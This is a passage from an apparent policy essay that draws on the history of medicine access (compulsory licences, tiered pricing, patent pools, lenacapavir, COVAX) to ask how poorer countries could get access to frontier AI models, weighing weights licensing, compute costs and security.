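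*On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) proposes a law that would let the British government order a drug company to give a named manufacturer the information and samples needed to make a medicine. The manufacturer would have to keep the information secret, use it only for that medicine and stop using it when the licence ended. The government would set the royalty and fine a company that refused the order.

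They argue that TRIPS permits such a law. The agreement forbids compulsory licences for trade marks but not for trade secrets. Governments have been reluctant to adopt one, however. The European Union and the World Health Organization both discussed compulsory transfer of trade secrets in negotiations, but both left it out of the texts they agreed in 2025.

For an AI model, the order would have to cover much more than a document and a sample.

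| What the user would need | Why | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the model itself | The developer and any company hosting the model |
| Know-how | To run the model efficiently and keep its safeguards working | The developer's engineers |
| Compute | To answer queries | Cloud companies and chip makers |
| Updates | The model will soon be out of date | The developer, for as long as the arrangement lasts |

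Compute is a particular difficulty because a licence does not supply chips, and few countries have a factory that could make advanced ones. TRIPS also restricts compulsory licences more tightly for semiconductor technology than for drugs, allowing them only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct.

A government could instead order the developer to serve certain customers, such as public hospitals, at a set price. The developer would keep its weights and supply the compute and updates. But this would require the developer's ongoing cooperation, whereas Merck could not stop Brazilian patients from taking generic pills.

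Compelling access also takes time. Even after Rwanda had come forward and the tablet had been approved, Canada's licensing step took just over two months. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. A contested order to hand over weights could easily take longer than three months, and by then the government might be able to download an equally good model.

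### When the developer is abroad

Brazil could override Merck's Brazilian patent without cooperation from abroad, but a Brazilian order can't reach an AI model's weights on a server in the United States. Gurgula and McDonagh acknowledge this problem for medicines and say they have no complete solution. A government could fine the company's local subsidiary or ask a foreign court for help, but without a treaty the court may have no duty to provide it.

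The developer could also leave the country. Abbott withheld only its new drugs from Thailand, but an AI company can switch off a service that people already use. And the American government might forbid the company to comply with a foreign order for access, since Washington has already barred foreign users from some of Anthropic's models.

An order is therefore most likely to succeed in the developer's home country. Gurgula and McDonagh cite the Defense Production Act as one law that gives the American government power to compel a transfer of secrets, and say Britain has no clear equivalent. A poorer country would need the American government to act on its behalf, much as Rwanda needed Canada, and would be asking for a technology that the United States considers strategic.

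Governments elsewhere still have some bargaining power. Brazil's threat to Merck was credible because Brazil could buy the drug from India. A government that can run a good open-weight model, or that controls entry to a large market, can likewise press a closed developer for a lower price. Small countries have less bargaining power unless they negotiate together.

### Does competition law already require access?

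Competition authorities have forced drug companies to share secrets before. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed a merger between Hospira and Mayne, the two main suppliers of five injectable drugs. The FTC made them help another company, Barr, manufacture the drugs to the same quality, and appointed an independent expert to check this. A 2017 order required the drug company Mallinckrodt to license patents and trade secrets for a biologic drug. KEI has found 37 American competition cases in which authorities required transfers of technology or know-how, ten of them involving medical technology.

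These cases show that an authority can supervise the transfer of complicated secrets. But they dealt with particular mergers or conduct that threatened competition, and do not create a general duty to share with anyone in need. An AI company does not necessarily break competition law by charging high prices for a model it developed itself.

European law goes a little further. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. But European courts have usually required proof that a rival cannot compete without what it was refused. The EU's highest court set out that test in a 1998 case about a newspaper that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. An AI start-up would struggle to meet the test while several companies sell similar models and others give theirs away. It would have a better case if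 one developer pulled far ahead and refused to deal with its competitors.

The EU's Data Act can require companies to share data even when it contains trade secrets, if the recipient keeps them confidential. The law mainly covers data from connected products such as cars and machines, and it doesn't give anyone a right to a model's weights.

### The security objection

A government with the legal power to compel the transfer of a model's weights might still have good reason not to use it. Each additional copy is another target for thieves, who could remove the safeguards. The company receiving the weights might also be less able to protect them than the developer is.

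Gurgula and McDonagh designed their safeguards for commercial harm. If the new manufacturer broke the terms, Gurgula and McDonagh would rely mainly on compensation, because a court order to stop might interrupt the supply of a needed medicine. Compensation can make up for a drug company's lost sales, but it cannot retrieve stolen model weights, and the people harmed might have no connection with either company. This is a strong argument against forcing a company to transfer the weights of the most dangerous models to anyone, including a well-meaning government.

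The objection is weaker against an order for hosted access, because the developer can keep its safeguards and watch for misuse. Some risk remains, since someone could steal a hospital's account and a government may itself want to misuse the model. AI companies have a commercial interest in exaggerating the danger, so an outside body should test any model that a developer says is too risky to share. If the model adds little to what people can already do with open-weight models, security is a poor reason to refuse access.

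## Do companies' own discounts and licences reach poorer users?

Some discounts and licences have reached very poor countries quickly. They have done less for middle-income countries, where drug companies hope to sell to a wealthy minority at a high price. AI companies now sell cheaper plans in some poorer countries too. A discounted pill is the same as the full-price one, but the cheaper AI plans usually come with tighter limits or a weaker model.

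### Why a company might charge poor buyers less

Tiered pricing can raise a company's profit and also bring in buyers who would otherwise go without. Suppose a drug has a marginal cost of $1 per patient. One hundred rich buyers would each pay up to $100 for it, and 300 poor buyers would each pay up to $10.

| Prices | Profit before research costs | Buyers served |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $100 | 100 × $99 = $9,900 | 100 |
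| Everyone pays $10 | 400 × $9 = $3,600 | 400 |
| Rich buyers pay $100, poor buyers pay $10 | $9,900 + 300 × $9 = $12,600 | 400 |

A company that can set only one price will charge $100 and leave out the poor. With two prices it earns $2,700 more, and no rich buyer pays more. In a literature review, Erickson (2018) cites economists who argue that, in theory, both the company and developing countries do better with tiered prices than with a single price.

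Charging the two groups different prices works only if the company can stop rich buyers from paying the low price. Each one who does costs the company $90, so 30 of them cancel out the $2,700 it gained from selling to the poor. If more than 30 do, the company earns more by going back to $100 for everyone, which leaves the 300 poor buyers without the drug.

A lower price isn't always an affordable one, either. In the example, somebody who has only $5 still goes without.

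### The trouble with unequal countries

Companies mostly set their price tiers by country, which works badly where incomes are very unequal. Suppose a middle-income country has 100 patients who need a drug that costs $1 per patient to supply. Ten of them would pay up to $100 and the other 90 would pay up to $10. The company earns 10 × $99 = $990 if it charges $100, but only 100 × $9 = $900 if it charges $10. It therefore charges $100, and 90 patients go without the drug.

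The average patient in that country would pay $19. If all 100 patients would pay exactly $19, the company would charge $19, earn $1,800 and serve everyone. So two countries with the same average income can have very different access. This may help explain why Cockburn and colleagues found that drugs arrive sooner in more unequal countries.

The company could also earn $1,800 in the unequal country by charging two prices inside it. Companies usually do this by selling to the government at a low price and in private pharmacies at a higher one. But private buyers are not always richer, as Moon, Jambert and colleagues point out in *A win-win solution?* (2011). More than 70 per cent of the market for tuberculosis drugs in India and the Philippines was private, and many poor rural people bought from private sellers because public clinics were scarce.

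### Discounts compared with generic competition

Competition between generic makers has usually cut prices further than discounts have. Moon and colleagues compared the original companies' published discount prices for 30 HIV products with prices from generic makers approved by the World Health Organization, and the generic was cheaper for 27. They also cite an analysis of more than 7,000 purchases from 2002 to 2007, in which the discounted price was 23 to 498 per cent higher than the generic price for 15 of 18 drugs.

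Some of the team worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which campaigns for generics, but the price gaps are so large that this possible bias hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only drugs that had a generic. Where a patent keeps generics out, the alternative to a discount may be the full price or no drug.

Discounted prices also tend not to fall further until a competitor arrives. In 2002 Abbott priced lopinavir/ritonavir, the HIV drug that Thailand later licensed, at $500 a year in Africa and the least developed countries, and it kept that price for seven years. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440.

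In 2001 the Swiss company Novartis offered a malaria drug to developing countries "at cost", for $2.40 per adult treatment, and the price stayed there for five years. It fell to $1.80 after a generic became eligible for purchase with donors' money, and to $1.50 after another company launched a substitute at $1.00. Novartis's costs may have fallen in those years, but nobody outside the company could check.

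Countries outside the lowest tier each had to bargain separately. In 2006 Honduras paid Abbott $7,775 per patient per year, about six times what Brazil paid, although income per person in Honduras was a quarter of Brazil's. Moon and colleagues think Brazil paid less because it had a larger market and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence.

The seller may also limit a discount to certain illnesses. Gilead sold the antifungal drug AmBisome for $18 a vial to treat visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease of the poor that kills without treatment. In Britain the drug cost $153 a vial. Gilead did not extend the low price to developing countries' use of the drug for fungal infections in people with HIV.

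A company's discount can bring a lower price than generic competition when the market is very small. Eli Lilly supplied cycloserine, a drug for resistant tuberculosis, at $0.14 a capsule in 2001. After Lilly stopped making it in 2008, generic makers charged at least $0.59. The programme that bought the drug had approved fewer than 50,000 treatments in nine years, too few for several factories to reach an efficient size. Even in this case, Lilly had taught generic companies to make the drug so that they could take over.

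### Sofosbuvir

Gilead combined tiered prices and licences on a much larger scale for sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that cures most patients in about 12 weeks when taken with other drugs. Gilead launched it in the United States in December 2013 at $84,000 a course, or $1,000 a pill. Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues estimated in 2014 that manufacturers could make a course for $68 to $136.

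Egypt, which had one of the highest rates of hepatitis C in the world, got the drug for $900 a course in 2014. This price was almost 99 per cent below the full price, but still more than six times the highest estimate of what the pills cost to make. Local companies soon produced their own versions, and within a few years a course cost less than $100 in Egypt.

In September 2014 Gilead also licensed seven Indian companies to sell generic sofosbuvir in 91 countries, including India and nearly all low-income countries. The companies set their own prices and paid Gilead a 7 per cent royalty. The licences excluded Brazil, China, Mexico, Thailand, Turkey and Ukraine, where millions of people had the virus. Governments there had to negotiate with Gilead, and many patients waited years or ordered generics from abroad themselves.

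Gilead did extend the list in August 2017, adding Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus, just as Malaysia was preparing to override the patent. Here too, a company seems to have become more generous when a government had another way to get the drug.

### When buyers copy each other's prices

Many governments look at what other countries pay for a drug before deciding what they will pay, a practice economists call external reference pricing. It saves those governments money, but it also makes a low price anywhere else costly for the company selling the drug.

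In the first example, suppose that 31 of the 100 rich buyers live in a country whose government refuses to pay more than the lowest price charged anywhere in the world. If the company sells to the poor at $10, it must also sell to those 31 at $10. Its profit is then 69 × $99 + 331 × $9 = $9,810, which is less than the $9,900 it would earn by selling only to the rich.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) buys vaccines in bulk for Latin America, and its contracts require sellers to give it their lowest price. Most Latin American countries are middle-income, so sellers wanted to charge them more than the poorest countries. Moon and colleagues describe how the British company GSK agreed to supply a pneumonia vaccine to the poorest countries at $7 a dose, falling to $3.50. PAHO could not get that price and at first declined to buy, but later accepted $14.85. GSK helped keep the two markets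 separate by selling two-dose vials to one and single-dose vials to the other.

The United States has adopted a version of reference pricing. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order demanding "most-favoured-nation" drug prices, under which Americans would pay no more than people in other rich countries. He wrote to 17 large drug companies that July, and most of them had signed agreements by early 2026. The industry earns a large share of its profits in the United States, so a company may choose to lose sales in a smaller country rather than let its price there reduce the American one.

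The policy does not directly threaten the lowest price tiers. The government's main comparison group was rich countries with output per person of at least 60 per cent of the American level, so a $40 price in Zambia does not count. The policy puts pressure on Europe instead. Eli Lilly raised the British list price of its weight-loss drug Mounjaro by up to 170 per cent in September 2025, although the National Health Service kept a lower price.

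Some middle-income countries may be affected indirectly. Brazil, for example, has long capped the price of a new drug based on its price in a group of mostly rich countries, several of them European. If companies raise their European prices to protect their American ones, Brazil's cap can rise too. Companies can avoid some of this by keeping list prices high and paying secret rebates, but then other governments cannot tell what a reasonable price would be.

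### Licences through the Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool arranges many of the voluntary licences that generic makers use. It started in 2010 with money from Unitaid, a global health agency. The Pool worked on HIV drugs at first and added hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015. Its staff negotiate with a patent owner for the right to license a drug and then offer sub-licences to generic companies that can meet the Pool's quality standards.

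The Pool's terms are generous to the generic makers. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, report that more than 60 per cent of its licences carried no royalty. In about 30 per cent, the patent owner typically received 5 per cent of sales. In the rest, the royalty went to HIV organisations in the country of sale. No licence was exclusive, and the widest covered 131 countries.

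The lists of countries are less generous. Drug companies often exclude the World Bank's upper-middle-income group because they expect to earn more by selling there themselves. Galasso and Schankerman compared countries whose income per person was within $500 of the threshold for that group when a drug joined the Pool. Licences included countries just below the threshold 56 per cent of the time and those just above it 18 per cent, although the two groups had similar populations, health spending and HIV rates.

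Galasso and Schankerman measured the Pool's effect by following 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Drugs in the Pool might have attracted more licences anyway, perhaps because they were better, so they also compared these drugs with ones the Pool had tried and failed to obtain. The results were similar.

| | Drug outside the Pool | Drug in the Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic maker holds a licence for a given country | 11% | 84% |
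| Chance that a licence leads to a launch there | 62% | 12% |
| Chance of both | 7% | 10% |

The Pool had a very large effect on licences but a small effect on launches. A generic maker that signs with the Pool gets permission to sell in every country on the list, including many where it has no plan to do so, whereas a company that negotiates its own licence for one country usually intends to use it.

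The original company also tended to pull back from a country once its drug was in the Pool, before the generics were ready. In the first four years, the chance that anyone was selling the drug fell by about five percentage points, though sales volumes rose by about 61 per cent from the fifth year on. The HIV drug dolutegravir joined the Pool in April 2014, and generic makers signed up within months, but two of the first to sign shipped nothing to developing countries until spring 2017.

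These figures probably understate the benefit. The sales data covered 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, the region that much of the Pool's work targets. More than half of the drug-and-country combinations had also been in the Pool for five years or less. The published version, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), repeats the main finding that the effect on launches and sales was far smaller than the effect on licences.

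### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, which prevents nearly all HIV infections with two injections a year, reached Africa much faster. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. Gilead had already licensed six generic makers in October 2024, directly rather than through the Pool, to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries.

Gilead's own version of lenacapavir, a drug for HIV prevention, reached sub-Saharan Africa in November 2025. The first generic doses reached Zambia a year later, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The generics arrived about 17 months after the American approval, whereas Wouters and Kuha found a median wait of eight years for essential medicines in low-income countries.

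Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a South African research institute gave money and advice to the Indian company Dr. Reddy's to speed up its generic version, according to allAfrica's *U.S. FDA Approves First Generic Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention* (2026). Donors had also committed to buy the drug, so generic makers could expect large orders.

Gilead charges $28,000 a year in the United States for lenacapavir, its HIV prevention drug, according to Royo Gual's *Lenacapavir, the revolutionary HIV drug, still hasn't reached Latin America* (2026). The promised generic price is $40, according to *Lenacapavir* (2026) by Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign run by ITPC.

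Only about 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first dose of the drug by November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Hetero begins shipments of generic HIV prevention drug to 3 African nations* (2026). In July, a Gilead vice-president expected 600,000 users by the end of 2026. That forecast may have included programmes that the 189,000 figure omits, but it still looks far too high. The Global Fund and its partners aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028, up from an original target of two million.

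Supply has been one constraint. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead could meet. Generics should help, and the Indian company Hetero plans to send 300,000 vials to Zambia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. If each dose takes two vials, as Gilead's does, that is enough to protect 75,000 people for a year. The Global Fund expects to deliver four times as much lenacapavir in 2027 as in 2026.

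A shortage of starter tablets may prove just as serious an obstacle. Anyone starting lenacapavir injections has to take four tablets over the first two days so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. Patients need the injections every six months but the tablets only once, so generic makers have less reason to produce the tablets. When campaigners asked in November 2026, one licensed company had no plans to make them and another was months away from applying for approval. Gilead told the campaigners that supplying generics was now up to its licensees. Make Medicines Affordable fears that in 2027 clinics could have plenty of injections but be unable to start new patients on them.

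### The countries Gilead left out

Gilead's licence excludes 14 Latin American countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, which hosted trials of the drug. At an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2026, protesters carried signs reading "Tested in Brazil, denied to Brazilians". Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) wants a price of no more than $40 in every low- and middle-income country, and has urged Brazil to consider a compulsory licence. In allAfrica's *Gilead, Governments Must Make HIV Prevention Medicine More Accessible* (2026), MSF complains that Gilead will not sell the drug to MSF's clinics.

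The exclusions follow the same commercial logic as in the example of the unequal country. Suerie Moon, who led the 2011 critique of tiered pricing, notes that licences almost never include the largest middle-income markets, such as Brazil and China. Gilead loses very little revenue by letting generics into Malawi, but in Brazil it would lose sales to patients and insurers who can pay much more than $40.

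In September 2026, Gilead announced a partnership with PAHO to speed up access in Latin America and the Caribbean (Gilead, 2026). This gives the excluded countries a way to buy the drug, but campaigners could not tell whether those countries would be able to afford it. Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) called for the agreement's terms to be made public.

### What AI companies charge in poorer countries

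In early 2025, AI companies rarely varied their prices by country. The standard paid plan for ChatGPT cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year, almost everywhere, and its main rivals charged much the same. The World Bank classed countries as low-income if their national income per person was $1,145 or less in 2023, so a subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in every low-income country.

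Companies then began offering cheaper plans in large Asian markets, along with much more expensive ones for heavy users. The last column below compares a year's subscription with an income of $1,145.

| Plan | Place and date | Monthly price | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | Most countries, early 2025 | $20 | 21% |
| ChatGPT Go | India, August 2025 | 399 rupees (about $4.60) | 5% |
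| Google AI Plus | Indonesia, September 2025 | 75,000 rupiah (about $4.50) | 5% |
| ChatGPT Go | United States, January 2026 | $8 | 8% |
| ChatGPT Pro | United States, early 2025 | $200 | 210% |
| Google AI Ultra | United States, May 2025 | $250 | 262% |

From November 2025, OpenAI gave new subscribers in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google gave customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 free months of its Gemini Pro plan if they had a suitable 5G contract. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that market forces will spread AI's benefits anyway, making efforts to share them redundant. These offers are some evidence for this in the case of basic chatbots.

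But India is a huge market, and the companies were competing for customers who might pay later. They have much less to gain in Malawi. A company can also end a free offer at any time, and for users who have come to depend on it, the only equivalent of a generic drug is an open-weight model.

AI tiers also differ from drug tiers in what the buyer gets. A Zambian on generic lenacapavir has the same protection as an American who pays $28,000. In early 2026, a ChatGPT Go subscriber got higher limits than a free user, but OpenAI kept its strongest model for the $200 plan. Dividing customers this way makes leakage less of a problem. An American software engineer could perhaps sign up for the Indian plan by disguising their location, but would soon run into its limits.

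API prices are harder to vary by country. Developers generally publish a single API price list in US dollars for customers everywhere. If OpenAI sold API access in Kenya at a quarter of the usual price, a Kenyan reseller could buy as much as it liked and resell it to companies in New York. A developer could cap each account's usage or check who the customers are, but a cap would also hurt Kenyan start-ups, which need large volumes to build a product.

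### Could a developer license a model only for poor countries?

A developer could in principle copy Gilead and license its model weights to hosting companies for use in 120 listed countries. The hosts would compete on price, as generic drug makers do. Large cloud companies already host some closed models under contract.

Leakage would be a much greater worry for AI than for drugs, though. A factory that diverts vials to a country outside its licence has to make each vial and get it through customs. A host that breaks its agreement, or a thief who copies the weights, can serve customers anywhere over the internet. In the first example, the seller could tolerate 30 rich buyers getting the low price, but one stolen copy of the weights could give all 100 a cheaper supplier.

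For its strongest models, a developer is therefore more likely to offer discounts on a service it runs itself, where it controls the price and which countries qualify. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could also use access to AI to put pressure on weaker ones. Discounts are well suited to this because they can be withdrawn overnight.

### Why a discount may not cover the compute

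Everyone on lenacapavir needs two doses a year, so if $40 covers making and delivering them for one patient, it should roughly cover the next patient too. The cost of serving an AI subscriber depends on how much they use the model, and some people use it hundreds of times as much as others.

Suppose a $5-a-month plan runs on a model like GPT-6.1 Sol, for which OpenAI charges API customers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the compute costs half of that. One subscriber asks 20 short questions a day, each 300 tokens long, and gets 500-token answers. Another gives an AI agent one long task on each of 20 working days, and the agent reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 per task.

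| | Tokens in per month | Tokens out per month | Compute cost | Profit or loss on a $5 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 180,000 | 300,000 | $1.68 | +$3.32 |
| Daily agent task | 40 million | 1 million | $45 | −$40 |

The developer needs about 12 subscribers of the first kind to pay for one of the second. Agents reread a lot of the same text, which developers can process for less money, so the true cost may be much lower. But even if it were a quarter of $45, it would be more than twice the price of the plan.

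Tiered pricing works for drugs because poor buyers can often pay more than the marginal cost, so the company gains by serving them. An AI developer likewise gains from the $5 subscriber who asks short questions, but it loses money on the one who uses an agent, even if no rich customer ever gets the discount. The developer will therefore cap subscribers' usage, move them to a cheaper model or leave agents out of the plan. To cover the compute in this example, the subscriber with the agent would have to pay at least $540 a year, or 47 per cent of an income of $1,145.

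## Who gets access when supply is short or withheld?

Discounts and licences help only if producers can meet demand. In early 2021, factories could not yet make enough Covid-19 vaccine for the whole world, whatever anyone paid. Governments that had paid in advance got doses first, and a year later most people in low-income countries were still waiting. The chips that run frontier AI are also in short supply, and developers withhold some models because they consider them dangerous.

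### Buying a place in the queue

Rich governments began signing vaccine contracts in spring 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In an advance purchase, a government pays part of the price early, the company spends the money on trials and factories, and the government gets some of the first doses if the vaccine succeeds. A cautious government had to order several vaccines in case some failed, and Canada ended up with rights to several times as many doses as it needed.

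By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University calculated that just over half of them were for high-income countries, where 14 per cent of the world's people live.

These contracts probably increased the total supply. The United States alone committed more than $10 billion and would have lost much of it if the vaccines had failed. But the contracts also determined who would get the first doses, and countries that could not afford to risk money on an unproven vaccine had to wait longest.

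Governments also restricted exports. In March 2021 Italy used a new European Union rule to stop 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from leaving for Australia. The United States gave its own vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies such as filters and the plastic bags that line production tanks. India's restrictions did the most damage to poorer countries. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, had AstraZeneca's permission and help to produce its vaccine for much of the developing world. When infections surged in India that spring, the government kept nearly all the doses at home, and deliveries to the international scheme COVAX resumed only in November.

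### COVAX

Gavi, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine research funder CEPI launched COVAX in April 2020 to buy vaccines jointly for the whole world. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 lower-income members. COVAX planned to share doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 per cent of its people. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

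Buying together also spreads risk. Suppose each vaccine in development has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. A country that can afford to back only one has a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, but a group that backs ten has a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will work. Poor countries badly needed this protection. Rich countries could buy it by signing several contracts of their own, and most did so even after joining COVAX.

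By the end of 2020, 190 economies had joined COVAX, but it started without cash and had raised only $2 billion for vaccines by that November, according to Gavi (2023). It was therefore slow to sign contracts. The first COVAX doses reached people in a lower-income country 39 days after vaccination began in rich countries, but large deliveries came only in the third quarter of 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) attributes the shortage before 2022 mainly to heavy dependence on a single source. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, about half the number it had planned to deliver by then.

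COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses. By October 2023, 1.76 billion of them had gone to 87 lower-income members, according to a Gavi board update (2023). COVAX supplied 74 per cent of all the doses that low-income countries received, so without it those countries would probably have waited even longer.

The table gives figures as of 8 December 2021, one year after the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial. The figures come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) and exclude China.

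| Countries | Full vaccination by 8 December 2021 | Estimated deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented if every country had reached 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 68.8% | 66.2 | 20 |
| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | 37.0 | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 22.2 | 347,500 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 2.7 | 200,000 |

Some of the difference in deaths prevented is due to age, since rich countries have more old people, whom Covid-19 was much more likely to kill.

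By May 2023, 66 per cent of the world's people had completed a first course of vaccine, but only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had, according to the COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership (2023). Gavi puts the figure at 57 per cent for the 92 lower-income members of COVAX, but that average includes India, which vaccinated most of its 1.4 billion people with doses from its own factories, so it doesn't reliably indicate coverage in the poorest countries. By then, doses had been plentiful for more than a year. RTI International attributes the remaining gap to the late arrival of vaccines, trouble delivering them within countries, and a fall in demand by the time supply improved.

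### How many deaths would fairer supply have prevented?

Watson and colleagues estimate that 156,900 fewer people would have died in the first year if every lower-income COVAX member had reached the 20 per cent target, and 599,300 fewer if every country had reached the World Health Organization's 40 per cent target. In low-income countries, reaching 40 per cent would have more than doubled the deaths that vaccines prevented.

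The researchers obtained these figures by fitting a model of infection and vaccination to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They then ran the model again with faster vaccination in the countries that had missed the target. Many poor countries do not record most deaths, so some of the excess death counts are themselves estimates. The study's range for the larger figure, 577,700 to 622,400, looks too narrow given how uncertain these data are.

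This calculation estimates what a larger supply would have achieved, but in early 2021 the world had to divide up a limited one. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, kept the total supply fixed. They simulated 152 countries pooling all their vaccines from January 2021 and sharing them according to how many people in each were still unvaccinated. In the simulation, 1.3 million fewer people died of Covid-19 by the end of the year.

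In the model, deaths fell by 39 per cent in low-income countries but rose by 22 per cent in high-income ones. When the model took age into account, so that rich countries kept more doses for their old people, deaths fell by 30 per cent in low-income countries and rose by 16 per cent in high-income ones. Even then, a rich country's leaders would have had to tell voters that more of them would die so that fewer people would die elsewhere.

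They could have avoided this by keeping restrictions such as distancing for longer. In that version of the model, worldwide deaths fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, saving about 3.6 million lives. This figure is much less reliable because the model assumes that fewer infections would have prevented or delayed new variants such as Delta, which had already appeared in India by late 2020, before any sharing could have started.

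The 1.3 million figure also depends on generous assumptions: every country vaccinates its oldest people first, 90 per cent of people over 60 accept the vaccine, and clinics can give out doses as soon as they arrive. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many poorer countries could not have delivered vaccines that fast. But they also assume that sharing would not have led anyone to build more factories, and extra factories might have saved more lives.

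In the model, most of the benefit of sharing disappeared if rich countries waited until they had vaccinated everyone over 40, because by then the virus had already spread through many poor countries. COVAX's first large deliveries came at about that stage.

### Why the patent decision of June 2022 did little

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents, trade secret protection and some other rights on Covid-19 products. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines only. The members agreed on a much narrower text on 17 June 2022.

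That decision lets developing countries authorise companies to make patented Covid-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent for five years. Governments could already do this for their own people under the compulsory licensing rules. The main change was to let factories export any amount of their output to other developing countries, without the order-by-order procedure that Canada and Rwanda had used. The decision doesn't require companies to share their know-how, and members never agreed to extend it to tests and treatments.

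No country appears to have used it. By June 2022 there was no longer a shortage. The Serum Institute had stopped making AstraZeneca's vaccine the previous December, with about 200 million doses in stock. The South African company Aspen had a factory ready and a licence from Johnson & Johnson to sell the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in Africa under Aspen's own brand, but it received no orders.

Even in 2020, permission to use the patents would not have been enough to make a vaccine. A manufacturer also has to know how to produce consistent batches, get regulators' approval for its factory as well as its product, and obtain the ingredients. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, wrote in May 2021 that his company's vaccine used 280 materials and components from 19 countries.

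### Copying Moderna's vaccine in Cape Town

In June 2021, the World Health Organization and its partners began the best test of how far a company can get without help from a vaccine's owner. They chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to learn how to make mRNA vaccines and teach others. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. Afrigen decided to copy Moderna's vaccine, partly because researchers at Stanford University had published its sequence.

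Moderna refused to help, but by February 2022 Afrigen's scientists had made a small amount of vaccine in the laboratory. Development after that was much slower, and no vaccine from the programme had reached the public when the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023.

The programme has had more success in training a network of 15 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries to use the method. One of them, Sinergium Biotech in Argentina, began developing an mRNA vaccine against H5N1 bird flu in 2024. These companies may be able to respond sooner in the next pandemic, but they will need something to make in the meantime, because a factory with no orders soon loses its trained staff.

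### Were vaccine patents the obstacle?

Drug companies said that patents weren't what limited supply. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, and nobody brought a copy to market. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, argued that a patent waiver would set off a scramble for scarce materials among companies with little experience of making vaccines, which might reduce total output. The industry pointed to its manufacturing partnerships and the billions of doses they had produced by the end of 2021. It also warned that investors would be less willing to pay for research before the next pandemic if governments took away patents in this one.

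Campaigners replied that Moderna's promise was a poor test because the company kept its methods secret. India and South Africa had asked for a waiver covering trade secrets as well as patents. Even that waiver would not have forced companies to share their methods, but several governments had funded the vaccines' development and could have required sharing in return.

Manufacturers can learn to make a new vaccine quickly when its owner helps them. Moderna signed a contract with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza in May 2020, and Lonza was producing the vaccine's active ingredient on a large scale within a year, although no company had sold an mRNA vaccine before. Médecins Sans Frontières and other campaigners later listed more than 100 companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America that they thought could make one. Many probably had less suitable equipment than Lonza. But if even a few had received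 the same help in mid-2020, they could have been producing doses in the second half of 2021, when COVAX was still short of them.

The companies were therefore mostly right about patents, but their argument does not justify keeping the know-how secret. Sharing know-how isn't always enough. The Serum Institute had a willing partner, experienced staff and huge factories, but its foreign customers still went without vaccines because all the factories were in one country.

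### A shortage that may not end

The vaccine shortage ended partly because rich countries could use only a limited number of doses. About 1.2 billion people live in high-income countries, so two doses each comes to 2.4 billion, and 11.2 billion doses were administered worldwide by the end of March 2022. Once rich countries had enough for their own people, their governments had doses to give away.

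Demand for compute has no such limit. In the earlier example of a $5 subscription, one person who gave an AI agent a long task each working day used as much compute as 27 people who asked short questions. A company that gets twice as much compute can run twice as many agents, so it may never have compute to spare.

Leicht points out that this makes AI unlike ordinary software, which Microsoft could sell to one more country at almost no cost. Anthropic was so short of compute in spring 2026 that it looked for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. A developer in that position has little reason to pay the legal and translation costs of entering a small new market.

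He also doubts that falling costs will solve the problem. A given level of ability gets cheaper with time, but the newest models have become more expensive to run. Falling costs will help a nurse who can manage with an older model, but a bank defending its software against criminals may need the newest one, and it has to compete with other banks for the compute.

### Models held back for safety

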